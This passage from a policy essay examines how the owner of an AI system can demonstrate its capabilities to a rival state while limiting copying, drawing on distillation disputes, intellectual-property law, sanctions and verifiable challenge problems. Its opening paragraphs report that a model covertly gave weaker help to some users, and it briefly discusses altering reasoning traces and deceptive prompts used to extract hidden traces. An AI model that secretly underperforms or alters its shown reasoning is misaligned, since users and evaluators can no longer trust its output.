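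Anthropic's customers faced much the same uncertainty in June 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it disclosed deep in a 319-page document that the model would quietly give weaker help with building advanced AI models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected strongly, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* pointed out that people evaluating the model couldn't know whether they were seeing the real Fable 5 or a deliberately weakened one. The article wrongly described the measure as a defence against distillation. Anthropic's measures against distillation were visible to users, according to the passage Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*.

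Anthropic apologised within days and began openly passing such requests to an older model. According to the statement in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company had hidden the limits because users can probe visible ones, so visible limits take longer to make robust. An owner might hide its protection from a rival for the same reason, but a rival that found out would be much less forgiving than a customer.

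Openly withholding an output damages the evidence far less than secretly weakening it. Suppose a system attempts 100 problems, and the owner refuses to show 3 of the answers. If 90 of the other 97 are right, the rival knows the true score is between 90 and 93. If the owner instead secretly weakens an unknown number of answers, the rival can't set an upper limit below 100 on the true score.

### Choosing what to show

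An owner can show a rival scores alone, answers, or answers with the reasoning behind them. Scores give a copier no text to train on, but any state could invent them. Answers are much stronger evidence if the rival can check them and knows that the owner had no chance to prepare them. A copier also learns much less from answers alone than from answers with reasoning.

The system's reasoning may help show that it worked out the answer, but this is limited evidence, because a state that already had the answer, perhaps from human experts, could get an ordinary model to write plausible reasoning for it. Reasoning matters more when the rival can't check the answer directly, as with a judgement about military strategy. In some fields the answer can't be separated from the reasoning. A mathematical proof, for example, is both.

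The table applies the earlier rule for weighing belief against lead time, with the same invented values. The rival's belief starts at 0.3, full belief is worth 40, and each month of lead lost subtracts 3.

| What the rival sees | Belief afterwards | Gain | Months lost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores only | 0.35 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Answers only | 0.70 | 16 | 1 | 13 |
| Answers with reasoning | 0.75 | 18 | 4 | 6 |

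With these numbers, showing the reasoning would have to raise belief from 0.70 to about 0.93 to make up for the three extra months the owner would lose. An owner whose claim is easy to check should therefore usually show answers and say openly that it is withholding the reasoning. In a hacking demonstration, the owner would let the rival confirm that the system got in but withhold the log of its commands.

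An owner demonstrating a system to a rival state has no reason to alter its reasoning traces. The owner can let the system reason normally, show the answer and withhold the trace. This protects the reasoning better than altering the trace would, and the answer remains good evidence of what the system can do. Altered traces make more sense on a public service, where customers want to see some reasoning and few are trying to measure the model's limits.

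Identity checks, bans and charges for blocked requests also suit a public service better than a demonstration, because they work by keeping copiers out, and the likely copier in a demonstration is the invited rival. Limiting the number of questions works much better in a demonstration than on a public service, because the rival can't open more accounts. The owner should also limit the length of each answer, since the rival could otherwise ask the system to include its working in the answer. Both sides can agree on these limits beforehand and see that the owner keeps to them, so the limits give the rival no reason to doubt the answers it sees.

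## Patents, trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements

Withholding traces and limiting questions reduce what a rival can copy. Between firms, the law mostly leaves copying possible but is meant to make the copier pay. Patents, trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements all remove the second premise of Arrow's argument, that nothing compels payment after disclosure, but they all need a court with authority over both sides.

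### How the law protects a seller

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling her invention, usually until 20 years after she applied for it. In return, she has to publish a description that would let a skilled person reproduce it. With a patent, the glassworks inventor could name the additive at the first meeting. If the manufacturer then used it without paying, a court could order him to stop and pay damages, even if his chemists had found the additive independently. The patent office doesn't look for infringers, so she would have to catch him and pay for the lawsuit herself.

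Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. The holder has to take reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as locking the furnace room and telling only the staff who need to know. She doesn't have to register or publish anything, and the protection lasts as long as the secret does. But the law forbids only improper ways of learning the secret, such as theft, bribery, deception or a breach of confidence. A manufacturer who buys a sheet of her glass and works out the additive from it may use what he learns. In the United States, the holder can sue a thief, and prosecutors can bring charges, with heavier penalties for stealing on behalf of a foreign government.

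An inventor who tells a manufacturer her secret without any promise from him has usually lost it. In a nondisclosure agreement, he promises before the meeting to use what she tells him only to decide whether to buy. The agreement binds nobody else and normally leaves him free to use anything he already knew or later works out for himself. To win in court, she would have to show that he used her information and not his own. He may also refuse to sign if his chemists are already testing additives, because signing would give her grounds to sue him if they succeed.

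### Whether protection changes what sellers do

If inventors hold back because they fear copying, more of them should reach deals once their rights are clear. *The Impact of Uncertain Intellectual Property Rights on the Market For Ideas* (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2007) tested this on 198 patented inventions that start-ups licensed to established companies in the 1990s. The study looked at when the US patent office told each applicant which claims it would allow. That decision took 33 months on average, but the time varied widely, and earlier research could explain only a tenth of the variation.

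About a quarter of the licences came before that date, so some start-ups sell without settled rights. After it, the chance that a still unlicensed invention would find a licensee in any given month rose by about 70 per cent, which would turn a 2 per cent chance into 3.4 per cent. The rate increased most in the first eight months, when it more than doubled. The 70 per cent estimate compares inventions within the same industry and adjusts for the year of the application and the length of the wait.

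Publication can't easily explain the jump in licensing when claims were approved. At that time, the patent office published a patent only when it formally granted it, about seven months after approving the claims, and the grant had no further effect on licensing. Fear of copying could explain the jump, but Gans and colleagues show that deals would also wait for the patent if buyers were hard to find or knew less than the inventor about what it would cover. Because every invention in the sample was eventually patented and licensed, the study can't show how many deals never happen for lack of protection.

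The effect was clear in electronics and biotechnology but negligible in software, where products change quickly and copyright offers some protection. It was also much weaker among firms in Silicon Valley and around Boston's Route 128, perhaps because buyers there have reputations to protect. AI is more like software than drugs, so patents may do little to help AI companies disclose their capabilities, even to other firms.

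Publishing an invention can help its inventor sell it. A 1999 American law made the patent office publish applications after 18 months rather than when it granted the patent. In *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (2018), Hegde and Luo found that companies then licensed biomedical inventions about ten months sooner on average, and were more likely to do so shortly after publication. They suggest that a credible central record made it easier for buyers and sellers to get information. The result concerns when companies signed licences, not whether they would have signed at all. Other changes in the industry around 2000 could also explain part of the difference.

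Earlier publication also let people learn about inventions they weren't buying. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with European "twins" that the 1999 law didn't affect. The American patents were cited more and sooner, a sign that the technology was spreading faster. An inventor with an enforceable patent can tolerate this because she can charge anyone who uses the invention, but a state that can't charge its rival would have to count the same spread as leakage.

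Some deals may never happen because the best buyer for an invention is also the one most able to copy it. In *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009) studied which of 1,646 start-ups funded in the 1990s took money from established corporations. Where legal protection was weak, a corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up whose invention targeted the corporation's own industry, but where protection was strong, it was more likely to. Dushnitsky and Shaver think that corporations won't invest until the founder explains the invention, and that founders are afraid to explain it to a company that could easily imitate it.

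Their evidence for this fear is indirect, because nobody recorded the meetings that founders avoided. The sample also includes only start-ups that found funding. Still, the reversal would be hard to explain if corporations simply disliked investing close to their own products. A rival state is like a corporation in the same industry, except that whoever discloses a capability to it has no legal protection.

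Legal protection can also deter buyers. *When to Sell Your Idea* (Luo, 2011) studied 1,638 original film ideas that writers sold in Hollywood between 1998 and 2003. A writer can pitch a storyline and get paid to write the script, or write the script first and sell it finished. Copyright protects a finished script much better than a spoken storyline. The table gives the estimated chance that a sold idea was sold as a finished script, by the number of films the writer had released through major studios in the previous five years.

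| Writer's recent major films | Sold as a finished script |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 or more | 74% |

Luo's explanation is that beginners can't get a meeting to pitch. Listening takes a studio's time and exposes it to a later claim that it stole the idea, so production companies routinely return unsolicited scripts unopened. Successful writers can get a meeting at any stage, and develop their best ideas fully before selling. For writers with at least two recent films, projects that studios bought as scripts earned at least 60 per cent more at the American box office than those bought as pitches.

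The published version of Luo's *When to Sell Your Idea* (2014) warns that stronger protection may shrink the market and hurt inexperienced sellers, because it makes buyers warier of listening to ideas. The warning rests on Luo's model, not her data, which cover only ideas that sold and don't compare stronger laws with weaker ones. A rival government could easily be wary of watching a demonstration too. If it already has a similar project, watching under strict rules against copying would give the capability's owner grounds to accuse it of copying later.

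Her model can also be used to work out what legal protection is worth to a seller. Suppose an idea is worth *S*. If talks fail, the buyer can steal it and get a fraction *δ* of that value, but expects to have to pay the writer a fraction *λ* of the proceeds. The less likely she is to catch him, the smaller *λ* is. Reaching a deal avoids the loss of (1 − *δ*) × *S* that theft involves, and the writer gets a share *α* of this saving. In total, she receives

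(*λδ* + *α*(1 − *δ*)) × *S*.

Suppose an idea is worth 100, theft captures 80 per cent of that value, and the buyer and writer split equally the 20 they save by agreeing to a sale. The writer gets 50 if the buyer expects to pay back half of anything he steals, but 18 if he expects to pay back a tenth.

### What is left when there is no court

Without a court, *λ* is zero and the writer gets 10. She could raise this to 40 by making the idea harder to steal, so that theft captured only 20 per cent of its value. The owner of an AI system isn't selling it, so these figures don't measure the owner's position, but they show why withholding traces matters more when the law is weak.

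Some law does apply between rival states, but patents are the least useful part of it because each one applies only in the country that granted it. An American patent gives no rights over what a laboratory does in China. The owner could apply for a Chinese patent, but if the copier worked for the Chinese government, the owner would be asking that government's own courts to stop the copying. International trade rules also let governments use patented inventions without permission if they pay. Patents are also published, so engineers anywhere can read the description of the invention.

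Governments keep sensitive inventions out of the patent system. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an inventor not to publish, and it withholds the patent for as long as the order lasts. Several thousand orders have been in force in recent years. China and Britain have similar rules. An order keeps the invention from being published, but it also leaves the inventor with no patent to rely on if she shows the invention to a buyer.

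The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement requires members, including the United States and China, to protect trade secrets. But it also allows a member to do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests during an emergency in international relations. A member may also withhold any information whose disclosure it thinks would harm those interests, which could include the evidence in a dispute over copying.

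A WTO panel ruled on the security exception in 2020, in a dispute about a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ. After Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar in 2017, beoutQ copied the sports programmes of the Qatari network beIN, and Saudi Arabia did not prosecute it. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that it excused Saudi Arabia for keeping beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not for failing to prosecute beoutQ. Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling never took effect. A state that had copied a military AI system would have a much more plausible security argument than Saudi Arabia did over sports broadcasts.

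Suing the rival state directly is harder still. Under customary international law, the courts of one state generally can't try another state for its governmental acts. Commercial acts are an exception, so a company might be able to sue a state-owned firm for selling a copied product, but it almost certainly couldn't sue a defence ministry for training a military system on what its officials saw at a demonstration.

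Private laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no sovereign immunity, but an American judgment against them is worth little unless they have assets that an American court can reach. Criminal charges are also hard to enforce against defendants in China. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and stealing trade secrets, and a decade later none had stood trial.

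### Whether distillation is illegal

Even inside the United States, no law explicitly prohibits distillation, as *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) pointed out in November. A company whose model has been copied has to rely on laws written for other purposes.

Contract law is the most straightforward. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains that companies tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced models, but that using it to replicate a leading model without permission breaches their terms of use. These terms bind only the customers who accept them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of conversations that other people held with American models through legitimate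 accounts. A laboratory that buys such logs may never have accepted the terms of use.

A trade-secret claim over a model's ordinary answers is weak, because answers sold to millions of people are hardly secret. American law also allows reverse engineering. The company has a better claim to the model's hidden reasoning traces, which it tries to protect and which copiers obtain through deceptive prompts. It might also rely on *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an American appeals court held in 2020 that using a program to copy public insurance quotes in bulk could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Collecting a model's answers to millions of questions looks similar, but a court might treat a language model differently from a database.

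Copyright offers less protection, because American law requires a human author and text that a model writes by itself generally has no copyright. Companies such as OpenAI also assign any rights in the output to the customer. They would find it awkward to argue that training on their models' output is unlawful, because they defend their own training on other people's books and articles. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

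何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that the White House, in a memorandum called NSTM-4, judged the main federal statutes on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate against large-scale distillation.

Congress has considered a more specific remedy in H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 April 2026, and the House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved an amended version a week later. The vote was 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on China and technology to the annual defence package, which is very likely to pass. H.R. 8283 is not among the three that Eastland names in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,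 chip sales*.

As introduced by Huizenga, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) targets "model extraction attacks", which are unauthorised attempts to extract a closed model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. An attempt counts as an attack if the copier gets round access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the copier's purpose from the number and pattern of its questions, coordination between accounts, or how the questions matched another model's development schedule. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the government could restrict exports to them and freeze their American assets.

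何 reports that critics of the bill think it relies too heavily on terms of service, which differ between companies and can change often. They would prefer a definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. They also want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, because the government might otherwise depend on what AI companies tell it. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office predicts that the export controls and sanctions would affect very few additional people and entities.

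The bill would probably not protect a demonstration, because it covers models that customers access through an online service or a similar interface under terms of use. A secret system that the owner shows once to a foreign delegation doesn't fit that description. The bill as introduced also gives a company no right to claim damages if its model is copied.

Whichever law the company used, it would have to prove that the copier collected its outputs and trained on them. To recover damages, it would usually also have to show that the training helped. The company may be able to tell from its own records who asked the questions, unless the copier bought the answers from someone else. Proving the training is harder. Greenblatt's finding that Kimi K3 sometimes calls itself Claude is suggestive, but text written by Claude is common on the internet, so a model could pick up the name even if its maker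 never questioned Claude. To show how much the training helped, an expert would need the copier's data and training records, which a foreign laboratory could refuse to hand over.

Chinese officials have a point when they reply that American companies use distillation too. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The comparison is imperfect, because Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

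Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses the accusations to "contain" Chinese AI. A Chinese company on the American list could reasonably complain that the US government was both accuser and judge.

### Whether a treaty could replace the court

A treaty against copying would work like a nondisclosure agreement between states. The closest precedent is from September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Chinese hacking of American companies declined for a while, but the decline had started about a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. The agreement also didn't cover spying for security purposes, and a government that copied a rival's most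 powerful AI system would certainly claim a security purpose.

A new treaty would have to define what it forbids, and the United States hasn't settled this even for itself. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill from October 2026 that would ask a federal standards agency to define "distillation attacks" with the industry. A treaty about a single demonstration would be easier to write because the owner knows which outputs it will show. The two states could agree that the rival won't train on those outputs or pass them to its companies.

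The two states would then need someone to decide disputes. States have often accepted international tribunals, but powerful ones tend to withdraw or reject the ruling when they lose. The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice in 1985, and China rejected the 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. This obstacle is smaller than it seems, because a state with convincing evidence of a breach can stop honoring its side of the bargain without a tribunal's permission.

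Penalties are also possible without a court. The treaty could let the injured state withhold something it owes the other side under the same agreement, much as WTO members may withdraw trade concessions from a member that breaks the rules. But no penalty can make the rival's engineers forget what they have learned. Although a court can order a manufacturer to stop buying an additive, an owner whose rival has caught up has lost its lead for good. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter copying.

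The penalty needed to deter copying depends on how likely the owner is to detect it. Suppose copying is worth 30 to the rival. The penalty must exceed 60 if the owner would detect copying half the time, and 600 if the owner would detect it one time in twenty. The whole concession in the earlier example was worth 40, so an owner could hardly threaten to withhold something worth 600.

Detection is the hardest part to replace. Anthropic found the campaigns against Claude by studying traffic on its own servers. After a demonstration, the rival has the outputs and can train on them on its own computers, so the owner has no traffic to study. A watermark wouldn't help either, because the owner can't query a secret military model to check for it.

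Even good evidence of copying might not settle the matter. A rival that was already close could independently reach the same capability soon after the demonstration, as DeepSeek may have done with R1, and a fair treaty would have to allow that. The owner might also hesitate to present its evidence, because explaining how it detected the copying would help the rival hide it next time. The two states could agree to let inspectors examine training records, but that would expose the rival's own secrets. Without some access of this kind, the owner should plan for the rival to use everything it is shown.

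## Reputation and retaliation in place of courts

People often keep promises that no court would enforce, because they want others to go on dealing with them. Reputation also matters when an owner demonstrates a capability to a rival. The owner will stop showing anything to a rival known for exploiting what it sees, and the rival will ignore claims from an owner known for exaggerating. The owner can also punish copying directly, for example with sanctions.

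### When a rival would choose not to copy

Suppose the owner gives the rival a demonstration every year, and continued access is worth *b* a year to the rival. In any year the rival can copy what it sees for a one-time gain of *G*, but the owner then never shows it anything again. The rival values a benefit next year at a fraction *δ* of the same benefit today.

A rival that copies now gets *b* + *G* and nothing afterwards. A rival that never copies gets *b* + *bδ* + *bδ*² and so on, which adds up to *b*/(1 − *δ*). It therefore does at least as well by refraining if

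*b* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *G*.

The left side is the value of all future access. If *b* is 10 and *δ* is 0.9, the threat of losing that access deters the rival from copying anything worth up to 90. If *δ* is 0.5, it deters copying only when the gain is at most 10.

Even a patient government may have a low *δ*, because *δ* also reflects the chance that the demonstrations will continue. A decisive lead in AI would lower that chance. If the rival thinks one side will win the race within two years, it has little reason to protect its access in the third year. The owner may also no longer need concessions by then.

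Meanwhile, *G* grows with the capability, because each month of lead is worth more when the system is more powerful. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China but could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation. This gives a rough idea of what large-scale copying is worth, though Chhabra was arguing for tighter export controls, and a single demonstration would leak far less than the distillation campaigns did.

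If *G*, the rival's gain from copying, is rising, restraint can fail well before *G* exceeds the value of future access. Suppose *G* is 30 this year, 60 next year and 120 the year after, while future access is worth 90. The rival would copy in the third year, so an owner who foresees this will stop demonstrating after the second. The rival then has nothing to lose by copying in the second year, so the owner should stop after the first, and the same reasoning rules out the first demonstration too. Real governments don't know these numbers, so restraint could last for a while. Still, a rival that doesn't copy when *G* is small may be waiting for something more valuable.

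Copying is also hard to detect. If the owner would detect it only one time in five, the rival's expected loss from copying is only a fifth of the value of its future access, and the largest gain from copying that the owner can deter falls from 90 to 18. Wrong accusations also weaken the rival's incentive not to copy. If the owner cuts off an innocent rival one year in five because it mistakes the rival's own research for copying, *δ* effectively falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and future access is worth only about 26.

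*b* may not even be positive. A drug company wants to see a small firm's next compound because it might buy it, but a rival state can expect the owner's next demonstration to come with another demand. The demonstration could still benefit the rival if accurate information saves it from a disastrous war. If *b* is not positive, the owner would have to offer something else that the rival wants every year, such as trade or help with testing the rival's own models for safety.

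### How founders protect the ideas they pitch

Founders pitch to venture capitalists even though these investors usually refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements first. The investors hear many similar ideas, and each agreement would give a founder grounds to sue if the investor later backed a competitor.

An investor is in a repeated game with founders as a group, even if it meets a particular founder only once. Founders and other investors talk to each other, so an investor known for stealing ideas would miss good deals for years. It would also gain little by stealing most ideas, because it would still need a capable team to carry them out. A rival state, by contrast, already has the engineers to use what it learns. It also has less to lose, because few other states would show it their best AI systems however well it behaved.

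Established corporations are more dangerous investors because they can often build the product themselves. In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008) studied when start-ups in five American technology industries took corporate money anyway. They did so more often when they needed resources that corporations were especially able to provide, such as manufacturing, and when secrecy or timing protected them. Waiting until a later funding round protects a start-up because its product is more finished by then, so a corporation that copies it has more catching up to do.

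An owner can protect its lead by demonstrating a system only after training its successor. The rival then learns about a system that the owner is about to replace. This works only if the successor is a real improvement and the demonstration doesn't help the rival build the successor.

In a later study, *How Do Social Defenses Work?* (2014), Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger found that well-connected venture capitalists could protect the start-ups they had funded. A corporation that mistreats one of these start-ups risks losing access to others. Anton and Yao's inventor threatens to reveal the idea to a competitor, whereas these investors can retaliate without revealing anything, by withholding future deals.

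A group of allied states could similarly agree that if the rival copied from one of them, all of them would stop sharing information about AI with it. Suppose the rival values access to each of three allies at 10 a year. With *δ* at 0.9, the threat of losing all three would deter a gain of up to 270, compared with 90 for losing one. But each ally would have to give up its own dealings with the rival over an injury to another ally, and the rival could offer any one of them a good price to keep sharing.

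### The owner's reputation for honesty

A state may gain a concession by bluffing, but if the rival finds out, it won't believe the state's next claim. In *The Might of the Pen*, Sartori (2002) uses this to explain how diplomacy can work even though states can easily lie. In her model, states face a series of disputes. If a state threatens to fight over one and then backs down when challenged, others stop believing it for a time. States therefore usually admit when an issue isn't worth fighting over, so that others will believe their later threats.

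Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) applies the argument to the Korean War. In October 1950, China warned that it would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. The warning was true, but Washington dismissed it, and Chinese troops were soon fighting Americans. Sartori argues that China had damaged its credibility by threatening to invade Taiwan and not doing so.

A bluff about AI would be harder to expose than one about missiles. If the rival refuses a concession and the owner doesn't use its system, the owner may have been bluffing, or it may be saving the system for later. Saving it is especially plausible for hacking, because an attack lets the victim find and repair the flaw that was exploited. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles collapsed partly because American satellites could photograph Soviet launch sites. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the photographs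 show roughly how much computing power a state has, not what its models can do.

The bluff may also come true before anyone exposes it. If a state claims a capability it expects to have in six months, it only needs to avoid a test until then. After that, the rival may never learn that the original claim was false.

The same arithmetic applies to the owner. Suppose being believed is worth 10 a year to it, *δ* is 0.9 and a bluff would win the concession from the earlier example, worth 40. If the rival were certain to find out, the owner would lose 90 in future value by bluffing, more than the concession is worth. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the expected loss would be only 9, and the owner would gain by bluffing. Concern for its reputation would deter the owner only if the chance of discovery were at least about 44 per cent.

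An owner can build a better reputation by making claims that others can soon check. For example, it could tell the rival in March how well a model going on sale in June will do on a particular test. Several correct forecasts would show that its officials understand their models and don't routinely exaggerate. The forecasts would lend less support to a claim about a secret military system, because the owner knew outsiders would test the public models.

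Accusations of copying affect this reputation too. Mistakes like the one about R1 in the American agencies' September advisory make it easier for a rival to dismiss a later, correct accusation.

### Threats of sanctions over distillation

An owner that doubts the rival will show restraint can threaten to take away something more valuable than future demonstrations. On 23 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies' covert distillation amounts to intellectual property theft (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department usually refuses to grant one.

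Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the accusations unfounded and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States acted on them, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). On 5 August, China tightened controls on drone exports to the United States and banned dealings with six American entities. But China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) describes these measures as responses to other disputes, including American restrictions on telecommunications and drones and sanctions over Xinjiang.

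No American listing reported up to early December 2026 punished a Chinese laboratory for distillation. The Commerce Department had already added some laboratories to the Entity List over alleged military work, including Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* quotes the academy's reply that the decision had no factual basis. Washington could no longer deter Zhipu by threatening to list it, and in September 2026 Anthropic accused Zhipu and other companies of unauthorised distillation.

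DeepSeek was not on the list, although a committee of US agencies had approved adding it in 2025. The administration held back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). Bessent's statement didn't commit him to list anyone, so the delay doesn't prove he was bluffing. But a Chinese laboratory that knew about the delay would have good reason to doubt him.

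The threat may have had some effect anyway. Khaleej Times cites one person familiar with the discussions as saying that Chinese developers, worried about the dispute, had asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

### Punishment for copying, or ordinary rivalry

A punishment deters copying only if the rival can avoid it by not copying. Suppose a laboratory values access to advanced chips at 50 units, and expects an 80 per cent chance of losing access if it copies and a 70 per cent chance if it does not. Copying then raises its expected loss by only 5 units.

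The clearest punishment for copying so far was for ordinary theft. On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. One was his start-up, Zhisuan, and another had given it seed money, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that the United States had used the underlying trade-secret theft law only once before, and never against Chinese companies.

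These companies could have avoided the sanctions by staying out of the theft. But the sanctions came more than two years after prosecutors charged Ding, and his case was unusually easy to prove because he had worked at Google in the United States. A state that copied a demonstration would do so on its own computers, which would make the copying harder to prove.

A week later, China's commerce ministry proposed its own rules for punishing foreign companies that steal Chinese trade secrets. Under the draft, the ministry could bar them from trading with or investing in China, and lift the penalties if they stopped or paid compensation. This would give companies a reason to change their behaviour even after being caught. But Steptoe points out that the ministry could also act over a threat to China's interests before any harm occurred, which leaves it wide discretion.

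The heaviest American measure, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, whether or not those companies have copied American models' outputs. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chip suppliers and data centres need a licence if a centre gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

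The rule could cancel out the benefit of copying. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. The extra six months or so is close to the lead that Chhabra thinks the United States lost to distillation.

The official reasons for the rule mostly concern rivalry. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's aim of keeping foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten national security. The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) links the recent tightening to a spying scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia. Anger over distillation may have contributed, since WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports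 that the Treasury, Bessent's department, helped direct the writing of the rule. But Bessent has given a reason that would remain if all distillation stopped. The day after the rule took effect, he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

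Such a rule may encourage copying. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to a question that takes a lot of computing to answer. The rule could also make distillation harder, because a laboratory needs chips to train on the answers. In either case, a laboratory does not get more chips by refraining from copying.

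China can also retaliate. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to earlier chip restrictions, then suspended the ban under a trade truce. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the computing rule. A week later, China extended the suspension to 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Both governments have reason to fear a wider trade fight, which discourages escalation but also makes it risky to punish a copier.

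Washington could still use licences under the computing rule to discourage copying. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The department could approve computing for laboratories that agree not to train on the outputs of American models, and withdraw approval after good evidence of a breach. A laboratory would then risk losing access to computing by copying, if it believed the department would keep approving licences for laboratories that kept their word.

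## Proving a capability by solving problems the rival sets

In 1535, two Italian mathematicians, Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior, each set the other 30 problems. Fior's problems all reduced to one kind of cubic equation, which he could solve because his teacher had taught him a secret rule. Tartaglia heard that Fior had such a rule and worked it out himself shortly before the deadline. By his own account, he then solved all 30 problems within two hours, while Fior solved almost none of his. Tartaglia kept the rule secret, but anyone could check his answers by putting them back into the equations. He told the rule to Girolamo Cardano in 1539 under an oath of secrecy, and Cardano published it six years later.

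An answer that is hard to find but easy to check can prove an ability without revealing the method. The two weren't fully separate in 1535, though. One of Fior's problems asked for a number that makes 6 when its cube root is added to it. The number is about 4.366, but a patient person could find that by trial and error, so it would prove little. The exact cube root is

∛(√(9 + 1/27) + 3) − ∛(√(9 + 1/27) − 3),

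and a mathematician who saw several answers like this beside their equations could work out the rule. They taught Fior nothing, because he already had it.

Factoring large numbers separates the answer from the method much better. A rival could multiply two secret prime numbers of 300 digits each and ask the owner to recover them from the product. No publicly known method can do this on existing computers. The rival could check the answer at once and would learn nothing from it about how the owner found the primes. But much of the world's encryption depends on this problem being hard, so the rival would also learn that it had to change its codes.

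### The procedure

Two states that distrust each other can build a test on this principle. Each step prevents some form of cheating.

1. Both sides agree on a class of problems, the number to be set and what counts as a correct answer. The owner can't switch to easier problems later or report only the ones it solved.
2. The rival draws the problems at random from that class, so the owner can't prepare the answers. If the class contains 10,000 problems and the owner has secretly solved 1,000, it can expect to have only 2 of any 20 ready. A random draw also stops the rival from choosing the problems it most wants solved for its own use.
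3. They fix a deadline and a limit on computing. This is meant to stop the owner from making thousands of attempts or giving the problems to human experts.
4. Before the deadline, the owner publishes a cryptographic hash of its answers, marking any problem it couldn't solve. It can't change an answer afterwards.
5. The owner reveals the answers. The rival confirms that they match the hash and checks each one, so a false answer gains the owner nothing.

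A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 program turns a file of any length into 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. The code doesn't reveal the file unless the rival can guess its contents. If the answer were a three-digit number, for example, the rival could hash every possibility and look for a match. The owner therefore adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveals the string along with the answers.

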